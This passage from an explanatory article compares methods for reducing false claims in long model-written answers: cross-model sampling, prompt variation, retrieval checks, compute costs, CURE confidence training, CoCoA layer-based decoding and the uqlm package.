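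### Drawing samples from several models

Tan and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This result somewhat overstates how much checking with a second model helps, since Llama is much larger than Qwen and probably knows more.

Pooling samples from different models doesn't necessarily remove a false claim that one of them repeats. Suppose a system draws five biographies from each of two models. A false claim that appears in all five biographies from one model and none from the other has support of 0.5, so a threshold of one half keeps it. A higher threshold removes it, but also removes any true claim that only one of the models produces. With more models, true claims that only the best one produces become harder to keep.

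Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, avoid this by giving better models more weight. Despite its name, their method doesn't merge claims. It first uses labelled questions to measure each model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty scores reveal its own errors, and keeps the models with the highest product of the two. For a new question, it returns the answer of the model k with the highest value of

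$$\text{accuracy}_k \times (1 - \text{uncertainty}_k)$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.40, which is higher than the 0.30 scored by a model with an accuracy of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.5.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | FACTOR-news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the models | 41.7% | 65.6% | 61.4% |
| Best competing method | 54.2% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
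| Fusion with semantic entropy | 51.3% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| Fusion with the best of three uncertainty scores | 60.8% | 76.0% | 81.4% |

FACTOR-news is a set of multiple-choice questions about news texts. The last row is less impressive than it looks because the best score differed between datasets and was picked after the results were known. Semantic entropy, the only one of the three scores based on agreement between samples, was the weakest each time and never beat the best competing method. Dey and colleagues used six older models, most with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and accuracy fell when they included too many of them. The results support choosing a confident and accurate model, but they don't show that merging claims from several models would work.

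Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models chose among 12 solutions written by Qwen3-235B. Choosing by agreement between the models beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams drawn from one model, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

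Labelled examples can help decide how much weight each model should get. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. He learned the weights from 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 whose outcomes came after every model's training cutoff. The weighted forecasts were more accurate than simple averages or any single model's forecasts. Kohli, by contrast, found that even when established weighting methods had access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

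Another alternative to counting votes is to compare the reasoning behind each answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026) find the step where several solutions diverge and have a model judge the evidence for each branch. When the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, this method recovered the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition math problems. It suits arithmetic better than biographies, because a claim like "Lorne was born in Graz" has no steps to check.

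### Varying the prompt

Asking for the same biography in several ways could expose errors that depend on the wording. Simhi and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. The models answered all of the questions used correctly in the original setting, and of the questions they got wrong in either the child setting or the Alice and Bob setting, they got only about 30% to 50% wrong in both.

The confident errors were more persistent than this suggests. They overlapped between the two settings by 7% to 36%, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, while random selections of wrong answers of the same size overlapped by 2% to 13%. Some errors therefore recur across settings more often than chance would explain.

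Studies of judges found little benefit from varying prompts. On Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, judges were equally correlated whether their prompts had the same style or different styles. Kohli tried three prompts and two temperatures, and the nine judges were still worth 2.0 to 2.5 votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič got better estimates when each sample had different instructions for approaching the problem, but the gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several prompts. Raising the temperature changed the error by about 1% at most.

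The difference may come from the choice of questions. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model could already answer, so another wording had a good chance of producing the right answer. The other studies included questions that the model may have gotten wrong however they were worded. Varied prompts seem to help with errors caused by context, but not with misconceptions.

### Checking claims against sources

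A search can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the models remember. Before the user sees the answer, the system looks up each claim and has a language model compare it with the retrieved text. The automatic graders in the biography tests use the same method to score finished answers.

Retrieval can correct both kinds of mistake. If every sample gives Graz as Lorne's birthplace but a civil register gives Linz, the system can drop Graz despite its full support. If only one sample mentions the Harcourt Medal but the awarding body lists Lorne as a winner, the system can keep the medal. The system has to look up well-supported claims as well as doubtful ones, because if it searched only when samples disagreed, it would never check Graz.

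There is little direct evidence for this combination. Douven describes a forecasting system by Halawi and colleagues that came close to the accuracy of human crowds, and attributes this to web search rather than to combining several forecasts. That supports using outside information, but the system predicts events and doesn't filter claims in long answers.

The check also introduces errors. A search may return pages about another person with the same name. The human audit of automatic graders also failed to confirm many "unsupported" labels based on web evidence, so a system that dropped every claim with such a label would lose many true ones. Keeping claims that many samples support unless a source contradicts them would lose fewer true claims, but it would leave some errors that the samples repeat.

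The web is also not fully independent of the model. If many sites copied the wrong birthplace from one another, the model may have learned it from them, and the search will find the same sites. Restricting the search to primary sources such as registers and archives reduces this risk, but for someone as obscure as Lorne it may leave most claims with no evidence for or against them.

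## What it costs, and cheaper substitutes

Sampling several answers, splitting them into claims and scoring the claims takes many times as much compute as generating one answer. The multiple depends on the scoring method and the number of samples.

### Counting the work

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for the extra work per prompt. Support scoring needs one generation for each extra sample, one to split the original answer into claims and one to write the final text. It also compares every claim with every extra sample. With ten extra samples and 25 claims, that makes 12 extra generations and 250 comparisons.

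Graph scoring also has to split every sample into claims and merge each new list into the pool. With m samples, it needs about 3m + 2 generations, or 32 here. The pool is about three times as long as one answer's list, so the number of comparisons rises to about 750.

Question-based scoring needs seven generations per claim: one to write a question, one for a first reply and five for repeat replies. Splitting the text into claims and writing the final text take one more generation each, so 25 claims take 7 × 25 + 2 = 177 generations. The formula for comparisons between replies gives 125, although the paper's table of running times lists 250.

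| Score | Extra generations | Comparisons | Generations in sequence before the final answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 12 | 250 | 2 |
| Graph | 32 | 750 | 12 |
| Questions about claims | 177 | 125 | 4 |

(The last column is an estimate that assumes unlimited parallel computing.)

A biography in these tests has about 90 words, while a list of 25 self-contained claims has perhaps 200, because each claim repeats the subject's name. Support scoring therefore requires generating roughly 1,200 words to produce one biography, and graph scoring at least 3,500. A smaller model can do the splitting and merging, but the samples have to come from the model whose claims the system is checking. If that model reasons before it answers, it has to generate its reasoning again for each sample.

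The comparisons take little compute only if a small classifier makes them. On a single Nvidia T4, a modest GPU from 2018, Bouchard and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours per model and dataset for support scoring and 7.5 hours for graph scoring. For 500 biographies, that is about 18 and 54 seconds each. The researchers left out a design that compares every claim with every claim in each sample, because it would have taken 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons per prompt.

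Jiang and colleagues have the language model judge whether each answer entails each claim. Checking a pool of 75 claims against ten answers would take 750 calls, at one prompt per pair. Self-endorsement needs even more, because it checks the facts before removing duplicates. If each of ten samples contains 20 facts, as biographies by the larger Llama 2 model do, checking every fact against the nine other samples takes 1,800 calls. Each call returns only a word or two, but the model must first read a whole biography.

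### What delays the first word

A chatbot normally displays its answer as the model writes it, so the user sees the first words almost at once. Uncertainty-aware decoding can't show any of the final text until it has scored the claims.

Parallel computing shortens the wait. The samples don't depend on each other, so a system can generate them all at the same time as the original answer, then run all the comparisons together. With support scoring, the user waits for one full answer to be generated and split into claims, then for one round of comparisons, however many samples there are.

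Graph scoring takes longer because each merge depends on the result of the one before, so ten samples and an original answer require ten merges in a row. Bouchard and colleagues also prompt the model to go through the new claims one by one before listing the ones to add, which can make each merge slower. Merging the lists in pairs would reduce the ten steps to four rounds, since 11 lists would become 6, then 3, then 2, then 1. The number of merges would stay the same, and the order of merging might affect which claims end up in the final list.

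Question-based scoring uses by far the most generations, but most of them can run in parallel, so with enough hardware it could finish before graph scoring.

A system that marks doubtful claims instead of removing them can show the original answer immediately and add the marks a few seconds later. The user may already have read a false claim by then.

### How many samples are enough

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. In tests of support scoring, Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one extra sample to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while samples beyond the fifth usually added less than 0.01. They recommend five samples, which reduces the work to 7 extra generations and 125 comparisons.

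That result concerns how well the scores rank claims, not how accurate the final text is. The test was not repeated for graph scoring because merging was too expensive.

In Wang and colleagues' test on finished biographies, self-endorsement raised the larger Llama 2 model's precision from 63.1% to 70.4% with two samples and to 73.1% with ten. Two samples therefore gave almost three quarters of the gain from ten. They also need only about 40 checks (20 facts from each sample, compared with the other sample) instead of 1,800, because the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of samples. The smaller model benefited more from extra samples, and Wang and colleagues expect it to keep improving beyond ten.

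Using fewer samples also reduces the number of possible scores. With two samples, the other answer either supports a fact or doesn't, so the user can't choose a stricter or looser threshold. Five samples are better for a system that needs to adjust how much it removes.

Wang and colleagues shortened each check by showing the judge only the five facts from each sample that best matched the claim, a step they call context pruning. This saved about half of the computation without reducing the number of samples, and the precision of the final biographies barely changed. When the method selected a whole sample instead of writing a new answer, pruning to three facts raised precision slightly, from 58.2% to 59.6% for the smaller model and from 66.5% to 67.7% for the larger one.

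Pruning shortens each check but doesn't reduce the number of checks. It would save little compute in a system that uses a small classifier, where generating the samples likely takes most of the compute.

### Scores that need only one answer

A model can rate its own claims without extra samples, but these ratings are less useful than support scores. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for support scores. On science and geography, the ratings had 0.58 to 0.65 and support scores had 0.67 to 0.72. Their prompt asks about one claim at a time, so 25 claims need 25 calls, although each reply is only a short phrase.

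Token probabilities are almost free when the provider reveals them. Their average over a whole biography had a correlation with accuracy of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for average support. For both Gemini models, the correlation between average token probability and accuracy was only 0.03, so a developer would have to test this score on each model before using it. The score also can't identify which claims are false, so it doesn't help a developer decide what to remove.

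### Training a model to state its confidence

Another option is to train the model to state its confidence more reliably, as *Think Through Uncertainty* does with CURE. The trained model reasons about the question claim by claim and gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. It then lists the claims with their confidences, and the system drops those below 0.8. The system prompts the model again to write the final answer from the remaining claims, with the confidence shown next to each one.

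The researchers wrote worked examples to show the model what to do. One is about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, which followed a clash between police and strikers the day before. The claim that police killed two demonstrators in that clash gets a confidence of 0.4, because sources disagree about the number, while the claim that they killed several gets 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, the final answer keeps the vaguer claim and leaves out the specific one.

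Training has three stages:

1. Teach the format. Llama 3.1 8B writes about 3,000 answers in the new format, an automatic checker compares their claims with search results, and a larger model corrects the confidences. The small model learns from these corrected answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, then teaches it to write relevant claims that someone could check and that match its reasoning.
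2. Correct the confidence. For each prompt, the researchers take an answer with poor confidence estimates and have the larger model correct them without changing the claims. They then train the small model to prefer the corrected version.
3. Improve the claims. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims and penalizes false ones, but it doesn't apply the reward to the words and numbers that express confidence.

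In the third stage, the reward for an answer with N claims is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where z with subscript k is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. The researchers use ε = 0.6, so a true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6. A claim with probability p of being true adds p − 0.6 on average, which means that including it pays off only if p is above 60%. With ε = 0, the model could add guesses at no cost. With ε = 1, even a true claim would earn nothing, and the researchers found that this setting made the model too cautious.

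The second and third stages are separate because training for both goals at once made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. As the model learned to write more true claims, giving nearly every claim a high confidence became an easy way to get a high reward.

The next table shows the percentage of claims that the automatic checker rated true. The comparison method, L2RF, also uses reinforcement learning to improve accuracy but doesn't produce confidences. FactBench is a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations.

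| Test | L2RF | CURE, stage 1 | CURE, stage 2 | CURE, stage 3 | Final AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4 | 83.7 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1 | 49.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 0.676 |

The untrained model scored 74.5% on LongFact and 45.7% on biographies. The paper's headline 39.9% improvement on biographies is a relative gain over L2RF, equal to 18.8 percentage points.

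Much of the improvement on biographies probably comes from the filter, which removes claims with a confidence below 0.8. Accuracy rose by 15.5 points in the second stage, although the training pairs in that stage differed only in their confidence estimates. The researchers suggest that better confidence estimates also help the model write more accurate claims. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to give more of its false claims a low confidence, so the filter removed them. L2RF had no such filter, so the comparison is uneven.

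The CURE paper also grades the list of claims instead of the finished text, so its results leave out any errors from the final writing step. It measures recall only on a separate benchmark, where CURE had a better trade-off between accuracy and recall than the untrained model and L2RF. It is therefore unclear how many true facts the biographies lost.

CURE's confidences are still a fairly weak guide to which claims are true. On biographies, the untrained model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC (0.691) than CURE's confidences (0.676). Support scores did better in tests by Bouchard and colleagues, though on larger models and with a different grader. The CURE paper doesn't compare CURE with any sampling method on the same model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by switching from sampling to CURE.

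The method also worked on Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, raising its accuracy on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4%. But only 24.6% of its claims in biographies were true after training, because confidence training can't supply facts the model never learned.

CURE uses less computing per answer than ten samples, but it may not be much faster. The user has to wait while the model writes its reasoning and the list of claims, just as a user of support scoring has to wait for an answer to be written and split into claims. Training requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a model that returns only text can't use CURE unless the provider trains the model for them.

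Training a model on labels from search results has one potential advantage over sampling. The model could learn to assign low confidence to certain kinds of claims even when it would repeat them in every sample. For example, if its exact dates for obscure people are often wrong, it could learn to assign them low confidence.

### Training on agreement between samples

Wang and colleagues point out that methods like theirs can also produce training data. A developer could draw several answers to each of thousands of prompts, score the claims by their support across the answers, and train the model to prefer the better-supported answers. Users would then need only one generation per question, and the developer would need no search results or human labels.

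This kind of training would reward any false claim that most samples repeat and could make it even more frequent, whereas an ordinary support filter leaves the model unchanged. The training could also discourage rare but true details. As with CURE, the developer needs access to the weights.

### Reading the model's layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, use these numbers to look for signs of hallucination while the model is writing. Their method, CoCoA, requires no training and only one generated answer. The hypothesis is that a fact's representation stays stable across the middle layers if the model recalls it well, and changes more if the model is making it up.

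CoCoA intervenes only when several next tokens have similar probabilities. It then writes a short continuation from each of them and measures how much the representation of each continuation changes from one middle layer to the next. In the main version, it chooses the continuation S with the highest value of

$$\log p(S)\,[1 + \alpha D(S)]$$

where p(S) is the continuation's probability, D(S) is the average change between layers and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, a larger D lowers the score. Suppose α is 1 and one continuation has a probability of 0.40 and a D of 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.30 and a D of 0.1. Their scores are −1.37 and −1.32, so CoCoA chooses the less probable one.

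On Llama 3.1 8B, CoCoA took 17.4 milliseconds per token, about 1.3 times as long as greedy decoding, which took 13.2. Integrative decoding with four samples took about 11 times as long as greedy decoding.

The improvement in accuracy is less consistent. On TruthfulQA, the share of Llama's answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 66.0% to 80.0%. Most of this gain came from choosing between short continuations. With α set to 0, which keeps that choice but removes the layer-based penalty, the share was already 76.3%. The penalty had a clearer effect on informativeness, raising the share of answers rated informative from 55.4% to 62.8%.

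The results for other models were weaker. Truthfulness fell slightly for Mistral 7B, from 72.8% to 71.9%. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, but the model also declined to answer more often, and the benchmark counts declining to answer as truthful. Among the questions it answered, truthfulness fell from 60.0% to 59.4%.

Subbalakshmi and colleagues also used FActScore, but on summaries of dialogues and news articles, where the model is given the source text. The score for news summaries rose from 0.889 to 0.924. These tests don't show whether CoCoA would reduce false claims in biographies written from memory. A misconception the model has learned firmly may also look stable in every layer.

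The next table compares these methods with sampling. The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Work for each answer | Access needed | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support filter, ten samples | 12 extra generations | Text only | 72% to about 90% of claims true in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Self-endorsement, two samples | 2 samples, 2 splits, about 40 short checks and a final answer | Text only | 63.1% to 70.4% precision in biographies by Llama 2 70B |
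| CURE | One long generation and a final answer | Weights, for training | 45.7% to 65.9% of claims true in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B |
| CoCoA | About 1.3 times the time per token | Internal layers | Between 0.8 points lower and 14 points higher on TruthfulQA, depending on the model |

### The uqlm package

Bouchard and colleagues, all at the health-care company CVS Health at the time of the study, have released their methods as an open-source Python package, uqlm, so developers don't have to build the whole sampling procedure themselves. The package includes the support, graph and question-based scores, and the filter that writes a new answer from the remaining claims.

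Along with the filtered text, the package returns the original answer, each claim's score and whether the filter kept it, and the average confidence before and after filtering. Bouchard and colleagues include this information because a filtered answer can look more certain than it should. Users see it only if the developer displays it.

Switching between scores in the package is easy, but each score needs its own threshold. For Llama 4 Maverick's biographies, filtering by support gave an F1 of 0.840 with a threshold tuned for support, but only 0.757 with one tuned for closeness. Keeping every claim would have given about 0.81, so filtering with the wrong threshold was worse than not filtering.
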